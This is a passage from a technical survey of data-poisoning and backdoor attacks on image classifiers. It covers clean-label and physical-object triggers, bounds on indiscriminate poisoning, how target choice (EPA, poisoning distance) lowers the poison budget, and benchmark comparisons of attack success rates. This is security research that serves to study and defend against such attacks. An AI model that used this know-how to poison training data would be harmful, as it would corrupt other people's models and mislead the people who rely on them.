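Here a is the share of images like the relabelled ones to which the victim's network fails to give the adversarial label, and b is the total variation distance between the distribution of those images and that of the generator's output. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.05, for example, the attack must succeed at least 92% of the time. The evidence that training makes a and b small comes from experiments, not from the bound.

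On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.1% of the images outside the adversarial label's class (45 images, or 0.09% of the training set) was enough for a success rate of 98.5%. GCB also had a success rate above 90% on Tiny ImageNet and reduced clean accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The small number of changes matters because a natural trigger also occurs in ordinary test images, which the network may then misclassify. As Xu, Yang and colleagues explain, relabelling more training images usually means more of these accidental errors. In their tests of FLIP with a single source class, average accuracy fell by 1.7%, but accuracy on the source class fell by 13.3%, which a victim who checks each class separately would notice.

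Anyone who inspects GCB's 45 mislabeled images can see that the labels are wrong. The attacker also needs a lot of control at test time, since the generator edits the entire image. In the experiments, the generator received each test image's true class, and no experiment tested what happens if the attacker gets the class wrong.

### Physical objects as triggers

An attacker can use a digital trigger only if they can edit the image file that reaches the classifier. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) instead used real objects as triggers, such as sunglasses, a fake beard, a tennis ball and a phone. Their poisoned training images have correct labels and don't contain the object. In the most successful version, the attacker uses gradient matching to make these images imitate the effect on training of mislabelled photographs that do contain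 it.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a network classify cats photographed with a tennis ball as koalas. The attacker altered the pixels of 27 koala pictures (0.23% of the training set) by up to 16/255. The victim started with a pretrained network and retrained all its layers. The attack succeeded 75.3% of the time, about as often as inserting real cat-and-ball photographs labelled "koala" (73.0%). Pasting the same digital picture of a ball onto mislabelled cats worked only 26.6% of the time, probably because real balls vary in size, position and lighting. Sunglasses were an easier trigger, since they always sit in the same place on a face. With 30 poisoned images (0.29%), the sunglasses attack succeeded 99.1% of the time.

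These results come from animal and face photographs that are much larger than CIFAR-10 images, so they don't show that physical triggers would work at 32×32 pixels. The attacker also needed to know the design of the victim's network, because poisons made for one design succeeded at most 2.4% of the time on another. Making poisons with several designs together solved this problem in the tests, but those designs included every one that the victims used.

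### Lowering overall accuracy

Clean training images push the model's weights towards correct predictions, so an attacker who wants errors on as many ordinary images as possible needs poisons that overcome that effect.

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at some set of bad weights w. Training can settle there only if the total gradient at w is zero. With N clean images and n added poisons, whose average gradients are g_clean and g_poison, this means

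N · g_clean + n · g_poison = 0, so g_poison = −(N/n) · g_clean

If the attacker adds 500 poisons to CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the poisons' average gradient must be 100 times as long as the clean images' average gradient, g_clean, and point in exactly the opposite direction. g_clean tends to be longer when the weights are worse for the clean data, but a single image can produce only a limited gradient at any given weights.

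In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Lu, Kamath and Yu derived a threshold for the share of poisoned data below which an attacker cannot reach a given set of bad weights. Their 2022 attacks could produce tens of thousands of poisoned samples at once, but in 2023 they still described existing attacks as relatively ineffective against modern networks. A backdoor mostly avoids conflict with the clean data, because clean images rarely contain the trigger and so training on them does little to make the network unlearn it.

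A loss of accuracy is also easier to notice. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time. They argue that a validation set would reveal the problem, so such a network would probably never be used. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so even a fall to 94% is unlikely to be chance. However, the victim needs to know what accuracy to expect. If the dataset is new and there is no clean version for comparison, the victim might conclude that the task is difficult.

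### What the attacker must control at test time

| Attack | What the attacker must do at test time | Images affected |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Nothing, if the target image appears as planned | One, or a few |
| BadNets | Add a visible patch, digitally or as a sticker | Any image |
| Hidden trigger, Sleeper Agent | Add a visible patch | Images of one source class |
| Narcissus | Change the whole image by up to 48/255 | Any image |
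| Checkerboard | Change the whole image by 10/255 | Any image |
| GCB | Edit the whole image with a generator, given its true class | Any image |
| Physical trigger | Place an object in front of the camera | Images of one source class |
| Attack on overall accuracy | Nothing | Ordinary images, mostly not of the attacker's choosing |

Someone who uploads pictures to an online service can edit every pixel, while someone walking past a security camera can only wear or carry something. An attacker who can edit the pixels could also use an adversarial example, which requires no poisoning. The backdoor's advantage is that one fixed pattern works on nearly every image, and the attacker needn't know anything about the finished network. The pattern works because of the poisoning. A clean CIFAR-10 network gave the adversarial label to only 5.2% of images with the checkerboard, compared with 95.7% after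 training on 20 poisons.

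## How the choice of target image and adversarial label changes the outcome

Papers on targeted poisoning usually report one success rate, averaged over many target images. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined how success varies between individual targets and labels. They attacked the first 100 airplanes in CIFAR-10's test set with gradient matching, tried all nine wrong labels for each, and trained eight victim networks per attack. The attacker could poison 500 images (1% of the training set). A 2026 revision changed the paper's title and some of its conclusions.

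The average success rate was 78.94%, but few of the attacks came close to it. Of the 900 attacks, 528 (58.67%) succeeded against all eight networks, while 157 (17.44%) succeeded against at most three. An attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified therefore can't infer much from the average. The average would probably also be lower if the victim networks had trained for more than 40 epochs, because gradient matching seems to work less well with longer training.

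### Ergodic prediction accuracy

With a linear classifier, an image close to the boundary ends up on the other side after a small change to the weights. Xu and colleagues suspected that something similar holds for deep networks, where images that are hard to classify should be easy to poison. To measure how hard an image is, they trained networks on clean data and counted how often these networks got the image right while they were still learning. They call the result ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA:

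EPA = (1/(M·N)) · Σ_m Σ_n [ŷ_m,n = y_t]

Here ŷ_m,n is the label that the network from training run m gives the target image after epoch n, and y_t is the correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The CIFAR-10 scores use M = 100 runs of N = 40 epochs each, so each image's score summarises 4,000 predictions.

Suppose three networks train for four epochs each and give a picture of a dog these labels:

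| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| Run 2 | frog | cat | dog | dog |
| Run 3 | cat | cat | dog | dog |

Seven of the 12 predictions are correct, so the EPA is 0.58. But all three finished networks classify the dog correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish it from one that every network recognised from the first epoch.

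Computing EPA requires the correct label, which a defender may not have for a new photograph. In the 2026 revision, the team added a "dominant prediction score", the share of predictions that go to the most common label, whether or not it is correct. In the example, this score is also 0.58. If 11 of the 12 predictions had been "cat", the dominant prediction score would be 0.92 and the EPA at most 0.08.

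### Consistently and inconsistently classified images

For the 72,000-run experiment, Xu and colleagues picked from each class the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

The gap had the same direction in every class but was fairly small for cats and dogs, where most attacks succeeded regardless. Clean networks were also least accurate on these two classes, at 82.66% for cats and 85.73% for dogs, versus over 90% for every other class.

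Attack success varied widely across three pictures of cars. Clean networks classified the first correctly almost all the time (EPA 0.9988), and only 16 of 72 attack runs on it succeeded. The second had an EPA of 0.6775, and 65 of 72 runs succeeded. The third had an EPA of 0.0275, and 71 succeeded.

The pattern also held for VGG13, a different network design. With "bird" as the adversarial label, gradient matching succeeded 21.9% of the time on high-EPA images, 78.1% on medium-EPA ones and 100% on low-EPA ones.

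### Images that clean networks already misclassify

The third car is an unusual target because clean networks nearly always misclassify it. If a clean network already classifies it as a truck, an attack with the adversarial label "truck" counts as a success even if the poison has no effect. The team excluded such cases from some analyses but does not mention excluding them from the 72,000-run comparison.

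Attacks that would succeed without any poisoning can't explain the gap, however. A clean network gives each image only one label, so at most one of the nine attacks on that image can succeed this way. Even if this happened for every low-EPA airplane in every run, the other eight attacks would still have succeeded 93.1% of the time on average. But many of these attacks replace one mistake with another, which is less of a threat than making a network misclassify an image it would otherwise get right.

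Two smaller comparisons avoid the problem. In the first, Xu and colleagues tried to get airplanes classified as birds. For the lower-EPA group, they used only images for which the fully trained clean network gave the correct label a probability above 0.98.

| Airplanes | Average EPA | Average probability of the correct label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9955 | 0.9985 | 46.8% |
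| Lower EPA | 0.9249 | 0.9999 | 90.5% |

The trained network was slightly more confident about the group that was much easier to poison. So an image's training history contained information about how easily it could be poisoned that the network's final confidence did not.

The second comparison used transfer learning and included only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. The team calculated EPA from the probability given to the correct label instead of counting right and wrong predictions. As mentioned earlier, Bullseye Polytope succeeded about 50% of the time on the hardest targets (high EPA) and 95% on the easiest (low EPA). The targets of its successful attacks had an average EPA of 0.589, compared with 0.912 for the failed ones.

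### Outliers as targets

Shafahi and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a smart attacker would choose an easy target. They attacked the 50 airplane images that their clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, using 50 poisoned frog images (0.1% of the training set) for each. The attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for randomly chosen airplanes.

They gave two reasons. Outliers lie far from most training images, so the boundary can move there without affecting many other predictions, and an image near the boundary needs a smaller change. The evidence was thin. If there were 30 random targets, as in the paper's other experiments, the difference of 17 percentage points is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Xu and colleagues' much larger experiment supports the general idea.

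Shafahi and colleagues (2018) found easy targets by selecting the images that the network classified with the least confidence. Confidence did not identify easy targets for Xu and colleagues (2025), but they compared images that the network classified with near certainty. Low final confidence may well be a warning sign, but high confidence is little evidence that an image is hard to attack.

### Changing the poison budget

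Dog images were so easy to attack with 500 poisons that EPA made almost no difference, so Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on them with fewer poisons.

| Poisons | Success rate, high-EPA dogs | Success rate, low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 375 (0.75%) | 96.3% | 100% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 125 (0.25%) | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 26.3% | 66.2% |

The choice of target matters more when the attacker can add only a few poisons. The 1% budget that many papers use is therefore a poor setting for finding out which images are vulnerable.

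A larger budget doesn't reliably make up for a difficult target either. In the 2026 revision, the team attacked the ten CIFAR-10 images with the highest EPA and the ten with the lowest. On the high-EPA images, attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time with 500 poisons (1% of the training set), 77.5% with 1,000 (2%) and 72.5% with 2,500 (5%), which is half the size of a class. On the low-EPA images, 50 poisons (0.1%) were enough for a 70.0% success rate. An attacker who is free to choose the target can therefore use far fewer poisons.

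### Where the measure fails

All these comparisons use images from the two ends of the scale, where EPA is most informative. When the team drew 200 airplanes at random, the correlation between EPA and gradient matching's success rate was only −0.144. This accounts for about 2% of the variation in success rate between images and is about two standard errors from zero. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, which accounts for about 26% of the variation. The dominant prediction score correlated more weakly with success, at −0.095 for gradient matching and −0.390 for Bullseye Polytope.

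Part of the problem may be that so many gradient-matching attacks on airplanes always succeed, which leaves less variation to predict. A defender could still use EPA to shortlist the most exposed images, but not to rank the rest with any confidence. A high score also doesn't guarantee that an image is safe, unlike the certificates that some provable defences give for single images.

The results for Tiny ImageNet are worse. In 2025, Xu and colleagues took the four highest-EPA and four lowest-EPA images from one class and attacked them with two adversarial labels. With 50 poisons (0.05% of the training set, or 10% of one class), the low-EPA images were easier to attack, and they concluded that EPA worked on this dataset too. In the 2026 revision, they reported different results at the same budget and concluded that EPA did not work on this dataset. The table gives success rates in percent.

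| Attack and adversarial label | High EPA, 2025 | Low EPA, 2025 | High EPA, 2026 | Low EPA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, first label | 18.8 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| Gradient matching, second label | 53.1 | 100 | 78.1 | 53.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope, first label | 3.1 | 78.1 | 71.9 | 34.4 |
| Bullseye Polytope, second label | 34.4 | 78.1 | 59.4 | 75.0 |

In the revision, high-EPA images were the easier targets in three of the four rows. The team suspects that networks learn too little from 500 images per class, so their predictions during training are too erratic to be useful. EPA on Tiny ImageNet also came from eight training runs instead of 100. Each group had only four images, as in 2025, so one or two unusual images can change the result considerably, and neither version is strong evidence about Tiny ImageNet. The link between consistent classification and resistance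 to poisoning is well supported only for CIFAR-10.

### Poisoning distance

EPA gives an image a single score, but it can be much easier to make the classifier label that image "cat" than "frog". Xu and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that also depend on the adversarial label.

The first is the poisoning distance d. It starts from a clean network with weights w and asks how large a single training step on the mislabelled target would have to be to change the prediction:

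d = the smallest η > 0 for which weights w − η · ∇ℓ(x_t, y_adv; w) give the target the adversarial label

This step imitates what would happen if the victim trained once on the target image with the wrong label. No attacker can take it directly, but gradient matching tries to reproduce its effect.

To find d, a program doubles the step size until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change until it is no wider than 0.0001. The search takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels on one network and doesn't require the training data. The team averaged d over eight clean networks.

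Suppose that only the last layer can change, that the constants b_k are zero, and that the target is a dog with features (2, 1). The clean scores are 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "frog", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The squared length of the features is 2² + 1² = 5, so a step of size η raises the adversarial label's score by 5η(1 − p), where p is that label's probability, and lowers each other label's score by 5η times that other label's probability.

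| | Adversarial label "cat" | Adversarial label "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of "dog" before the step | 2 | 4 |
| Rise in the adversarial label's score | 4.41η | 4.92η |
| Fall in the score for "dog" | 4.33η | 4.33η |
| Step at which the scores are equal | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The poisoning distance is almost twice as long for "frog" as for "cat", which suggests that "cat" is the easier label for this dog.

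### A lower bound on the budget

The second measure estimates how many poisons an attacker would need to bring the victim's training to the weights that this single step produces. It uses the threshold that Lu, Kamath and Yu derived in 2023 for attacks on overall accuracy, which starts from the same condition for training to settle at weights w: N · g_clean + n · g_poison = 0. Taking the dot product with w gives N · (w · g_clean) = −n · (w · g_poison). For a linear classifier with c classes and the cross-entropy loss, −w · g_poison can't exceed a fixed number, whatever the poisons look like. This number is W((c − 1)/e), where e is about 2.718 and W is Lambert's function: W(a) is the number u for which u · exp(u) = a. It follows that

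n/N ≥ τ, where τ = max(0, w · g_clean / W((c − 1)/e))

The denominator of τ is about 1.10 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 3.15 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. For example, if w · g_clean is 0.0022 on CIFAR-10, τ is 0.0022 / 1.10 = 0.002, so the attacker needs at least 100 poisoned images for 50,000 clean ones. τ is larger when the gradient on the clean images pushes the model more strongly away from the attacker's weights.

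It makes more sense to treat τ as a score for comparing labels because, despite its name, it is not a lower bound on the budget a real attack needs. It refers to one set of weights, and a network can misclassify the target with many others, some of which may require fewer poisons. Xu and colleagues also applied the result to deep networks, but the theorem they cite covers two-class linear models.

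### Easy and hard adversarial labels

To test both measures, Xu and colleagues used the 72,000 runs to find the easiest and hardest adversarial labels for each class. This time they excluded any combination of image and label where at least one clean network ended its training by predicting that label, since the attack could succeed there without poisoning. This removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations. Each pair of figures in the table gives the hardest label first, then the easiest.

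| Correct class | Success rate (%) | Poisoning distance | τ (% of clean images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 57 / 74 | 0.119 / 0.105 | 0.237 / 0.190 |
| Automobile | 83 / 90 | 0.124 / 0.112 | 0.171 / 0.097 |
| Bird | 60 / 84 | 0.114 / 0.097 | 0.237 / 0.140 |
| Cat | 92 / 99 | 0.093 / 0.095 | 0.049 / 0.043 |
| Deer | 86 / 99 | 0.123 / 0.092 | 0.221 / 0.117 |
| Dog | 91 / 98 | 0.115 / 0.102 | 0.095 / 0.246 |
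| Frog | 83 / 98 | 0.137 / 0.112 | 0.197 / 0.158 |
| Horse | 69 / 87 | 0.106 / 0.137 | 0.081 / 0.123 |
| Ship | 67 / 93 | 0.119 / 0.085 | 0.336 / 0.232 |
| Truck | 80 / 95 | 0.125 / 0.106 | 0.130 / 0.058 |

The adversarial label makes the most difference for ships, at 26 percentage points, and the least for automobiles, cats and dogs, at seven. The poisoning distance and τ should both be lower for the easiest label. The poisoning distance is lower in every class except cats and horses, and τ is lower in every class except dogs and horses. If a coin toss decided the result for each class, a given measure would be lower in at least eight of the ten classes about 5% of the time.

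Both measures also vary a lot between images of the same class. For airplanes, the average distance differs by 0.014 between the two labels, but its standard deviation across images is 0.030 to 0.042. The measures describe a tendency and will often be wrong about a single image.

Two simpler predictors did worse: the probability that a fully trained clean network gives to the adversarial label, and how often clean networks predict that label during training. The second was clearly higher for the easiest label only in the case of frogs. However, the test put both predictors at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the team had already excluded the labels that clean networks sometimes end up predicting, which are probably the ones these predictors would identify best.

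The new measures were also more useful than EPA for images with similar EPA scores. When the team sorted the high-EPA images into ten tiers by each measure, the success rate varied much more across the d or τ tiers than across the EPA tiers. The same was true of the low-EPA images.

### Fixed class pairs

Many papers test only one combination of correct class and adversarial label. Shafahi and colleagues mostly tried to get airplanes classified as frogs, and Zhu and colleagues always tried to get frogs classified as ships. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their experiment with birds and dogs to check that the result did not depend on the classes, but two of the 90 possible pairs are too few to establish that.

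Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated both attacks and compared the original pairs with randomly chosen ones, using 100 trials for each rate.

| Attack | Original pair | Success rate, original pair | Success rate, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, all layers retrained | Airplane to frog | 80% | 92% |
| Convex Polytope, frozen extractor | Frog to ship | 83% | 88% |

They concluded that success rates depend strongly on the pair of classes, but their numbers support a weaker claim. The gap for feature collision is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but the gap for Convex Polytope is only about one standard error. In both cases the original pair was, if anything, harder than average, so the original papers didn't exaggerate their attacks by choosing these classes.

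For Bullseye Polytope, by contrast, Aghakhani and colleagues found the frog-to-ship pair easier than average. A pair that is hard for one attack may be easy for another, so random pairs are safer for comparisons. An average over pairs still hides the differences between individual images, which in Xu and colleagues' data are larger than the differences between most labels.

### When the target is flipped

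The results above assume that the victim's network receives exactly the image that the attacker planned for. Schwarzschild and colleagues couldn't photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again, so they flipped the target images instead. Flipping cut Convex Polytope's success rate from 88% to 40% and feature collision's from 92% to 7%.

Convex Polytope may have been less affected because it surrounds the target with poisons instead of aiming at a single point. The feature-collision poisons in this test also contained a faint copy of the target's pixels, which no longer lined up after the flip.

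Schwarzschild and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for photographs taken under new conditions, since a flip is a simple change. That bound may underestimate the attacks. The victim networks in this test were trained without augmentation, so they had not learned to treat mirrored images alike. Most real networks are trained on flipped images and probably give a flipped target features closer to those of the original. However, a new viewpoint shows parts of the object that a flip does not.

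### Covering several views of an object

For transfer learning, Aghakhani and colleagues averaged the features of several photographs of the same car. They chose "frog" as the adversarial label because networks trained on CIFAR-10 most often mistook these cars for ships, and with "ship" as the label they would have counted ordinary mistakes as successes.

*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem for gradient matching. Poisons made from one photograph of a car worked mainly on photographs from similar angles. Flipping and shifting that photograph digitally didn't help, presumably because these edits add no information about the car's other sides.

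They argued that gradient matching does not account for the size of the gradients. The mislabelled target has a large gradient, while the correctly labelled poisons have small ones. If a poison's gradient points in the right direction but is very small, it may barely move the weights, and the clean images can easily cancel its effect. A larger gradient lowers the attacker's loss further, which also helps with images that resemble the target.

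Chen and colleagues therefore combined the objective of ordinary gradient matching, here called D_cos, with a second quantity that also depends on the gradients' lengths:

The squared distance between the two gradients is D_dist = ‖g_adv − g_poison‖². If g_adv is (3, 4) and g_poison is (0.3, 0.4), the directions match and D_cos is 0, but D_dist is 20.25 because the poisons' gradient is a tenth as long. With g_poison = (3, 3), D_cos rises to 0.01, but D_dist falls to 1.

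One version of the attack minimises the product D_cos · D_dist, and another minimises a sum in which the distance is first scaled by the length of g_adv. The product is zero for (0.3, 0.4) because that gradient is perfectly aligned with g_adv, regardless of its length. In practice, small perturbations don't produce perfect alignment, so D_dist still has an effect.

For the main test, Chen and colleagues used turntable photographs of 20 cars, about 100 per car. The attacker knew the network design, had ten photographs of a car from different angles, and could poison 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%) with a bound of 16/255. The table shows, in percent, how often the victim's network gave the adversarial label to the other photographs of that car.

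| Victim's network | No poisons | Direction only | Distance only | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet64 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 75.4 | 82.3 | 76.5 |
| VGG11 | 0.7 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.1 | 82.4 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.6 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 73.7 | 81.9 |

The product objective beat matching by direction alone by an average of 19.49 percentage points. More than half of this gain comes from ConvNet64, a small network, and the gain on ResNet-18 was only 7.7 points. Matching by direction alone already worked on 82.4% of unseen views on ResNet-18, so having ten photographs from different angles seems to matter more than the new objective. More photographs raised the success rate further but take more work to collect.

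The new objective helped more when the attacker didn't know the network design. Poisons made using VGG11 and the product succeeded 80.2% of the time on ResNet-18 and 74.4% on MobileNetV2, compared with 61.1% and 41.5% for poisons made using direction alone.

Data augmentation was a bigger obstacle. The success rate on ResNet-18 was 90.1% when both the attacker and the victim used it, 62.9% when only the victim did, and 33.6% when only the attacker did. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim trains is therefore safer leaving augmentation out. The attack also needed fairly large pixel changes and performed reasonably well only at bounds of 8/255 or more.

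Cars on a turntable still have much the same lighting in every photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore photographed five other objects from different angles in two scenes, which also changed the background and the light. They gave the attacker ten photographs from each scene and attacked networks trained on 100 classes of ImageNet, with a bound of 8/255 and a budget of 0.5% (roughly 640 images). The attack succeeded on 54.92% of the remaining photographs, compared with none when there were no poisons. The attacker had pictures from both scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work in a new one.

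## Success rates under equal conditions

An attack's success rate depends on the victim's network, the training method, the perturbation bound and the size of the dataset, as well as on the target image and the adversarial label. The original papers differed on all of the first four. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated four attacks in their original setups and changed one condition at a time. They then built a benchmark and used it to compare six attacks under the same rules.

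### Four attacks, four different tests

| Attack | Victim | Poisons | Perturbation bound | Success rate when recreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Small AlexNet, all layers retrained | 50 (0.1%) | None | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | ResNet-18, new last layer | 5 (1%) | 25.5/255 | 88% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | Narrow ResNet, trained from scratch | 500 (1%) | 16/255 | 86% |
| Hidden trigger | Modified AlexNet, new last layer | 800 (1.6%) | 16/255 | 69% |

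These rates are weak evidence of which attack is strongest. Feature collision has the highest rate, but it had no fixed limit on pixel changes and was tested on a small network that few people still use. In every setup except the label-consistent backdoor's, the victim's network was already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the poisons could influence only the end of training.

The original experiments also had few trials. The feature-collision paper used 30 trials per experiment, the Convex Polytope paper 50, and the hidden-trigger paper only 10 on CIFAR-10.

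### How large a gap chance can produce

The table gives the standard error of a success rate p over N trials, √(p(1−p)/N), in percentage points, for the values of N used in the benchmark and in a 2026 study.

| Measured rate | 20 trials | 25 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 11.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

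The standard error of the gap between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If two attacks are equally good, chance produces a gap of more than two standard errors only about 5% of the time. For rates near 50%, two standard errors is 14 percentage points with 100 trials per attack, 28 with 25 and 32 with 20.

At observed success rates of 0% and 100%, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore used p = 50% in the formula whenever there were fewer than five successes or failures. An attack with a true success rate of 86% will succeed in all of 20 trials about 5% of the time, so a perfect score over 20 trials doesn't rule out that rate. Likewise, no successes in 25 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

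The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but runs that share a target image are not. Geiping and colleagues measured a success rate of 32.5% by training eight networks on each of ten poisoned datasets. Treating all 80 runs as independent would give a standard error of 5.2 points, but they calculated it from the averages for the ten datasets and got 12.3. Some targets are much easier than others, so training more networks on the same ten targets makes the overall average only slightly more reliable.

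### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one feature of each of the four recreated setups. The table shows success rates in percent, mostly from 100 trials.

| Change | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Augmentation and normalisation, Adam | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Augmentation and normalisation, SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
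| ResNet-18 as the network | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Bound of 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's network design unknown | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Normalisation rescales the colour values before they enter the network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the batch-by-batch updating described earlier, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

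Augmentation weakened every attack. The hidden-trigger setup already used SGD and normalisation, so augmentation alone must explain the drop in that attack's success rate from 69% to 11%. But none of the poisons in these attacks were designed to withstand augmentation. Gradient matching regained most of its success once the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poisons, so the low figures aren't evidence that augmentation is a reliable defence.

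The evidence on the optimiser is weaker. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. That holds for Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% to 12% when SGD replaced Adam, a gap of more than four standard errors. Feature collision did nine points better with SGD, a difference that chance could explain.

Feature collision depended heavily on its original network and nearly always failed on ResNet-18. The 8/255 bound reduced its success almost as much as the change of network did, partly because the bound rules out blending 30% of the target image into each poison. The label-consistent backdoor succeeded less often because the bound also applies to the trigger in the training images, which leaves only a faint patch to learn from. Success fell by eight points for Convex Polytope and ten for the hidden trigger, but each drop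 is about 1.5 standard errors, so it isn't clear that the tighter bound caused either.

Pretraining on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 is more realistic. It weakened three attacks but raised Convex Polytope's success rate to 100%. Features learned from other classes probably separate the CIFAR-10 classes less cleanly, which may make the decision boundary easier to move.

When the victim used a network architecture that the attacker didn't have, three attacks succeeded in 16% of trials or fewer. The label-consistent backdoor kept its 86% success rate only because its original setup already used different networks for making the poisons and testing them.

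The backdoors' success rates also depended on the patch. Shrinking the hidden-trigger attack's patch from 8×8 pixels to 3×3 lowered the attack's success rate from 69% to 20%. Replacing the label-consistent backdoor's patch picture with the hidden-trigger attack's, without changing the patch size, lowered the backdoor's success rate from 86% to 2%.

### Keeping the share of poisons at 1%

Researchers often treat a 1% budget as a standard condition. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to CIFAR-10's full 50,000. They otherwise used each attack's original setup. Success rates are in percent.

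| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 67 | 98 | 2 | 43 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 72 | 82 | 4 | 55 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 72 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

Convex Polytope's success rate is 54 points higher than feature collision's with 500 training images, but 52 points lower with 50,000. Judging by their standard errors, most of these rates come from about 50 trials each, but chance can't produce a reversal that large. The label-consistent backdoor hardly works with 100 poisons and nearly always works with 500, which suggests that the attack needs a minimum number of patched images when the network is trained from scratch, whatever their share of the training set.

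The reason for the decline in Convex Polytope's success rate is less clear. A larger training set contains more clean images close to the target, which can keep the decision boundary where it is. The attacker also has to coordinate 100 times as many poisons in the same number of optimisation rounds.

The order of the attacks also changed when Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test under their benchmark's transfer-learning rules. Convex Polytope succeeded 33% of the time with 25 poisons and 4% with 500, while feature collision succeeded 22% and 18% of the time. The benchmark uses 25 poisons, which gave Convex Polytope its highest success rate of the sizes they tried.

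### The benchmark's rules

The benchmark limits the perturbation in every poison to 8/255 and draws the target images, base images and classes at random. It uses the same draws for every attack, so no attack gets easier targets than another. Backdoor attacks may use any 5×5 patch.

| | CIFAR-10, transfer learning | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, transfer learning | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
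|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Poisons | 25 (1%) | 500 (1%) | 250 (0.5%) | 250 (0.25%) |
| Poisons as a share of one class | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Pretraining data | CIFAR-100 | None | The other 100 classes | None |
| Attacker's network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | VGG16 |
| Trials | 100 | 100 per network | 100 | 25 |

In the white-box transfer tests, the victim uses the same feature extractor as the attacker. In the black-box tests, the attacker makes the poisons with that extractor, but the victim uses a different architecture. The black-box score is the average over two victim architectures: VGG11 and MobileNetV2 for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 for Tiny ImageNet.

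When the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, the score is the average of the results on ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. The attacker doesn't know the victim's final weights, even when the architecture is the same. To join the online leaderboard kept by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, researchers must publish all 100 sets of poisons so that others can check a score without regenerating the poisons.

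### The 2021 results

The table shows the benchmark's success rates in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, white-box transfer | Tiny ImageNet, black-box transfer | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
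| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26.0 | – | – | 32.0 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden trigger | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Bullseye Polytope succeeds far more often than the other attacks when the attacker has the victim's feature extractor, and the difference is too large to be due to chance on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. It loses nearly all of that advantage when the victim uses a different extractor.

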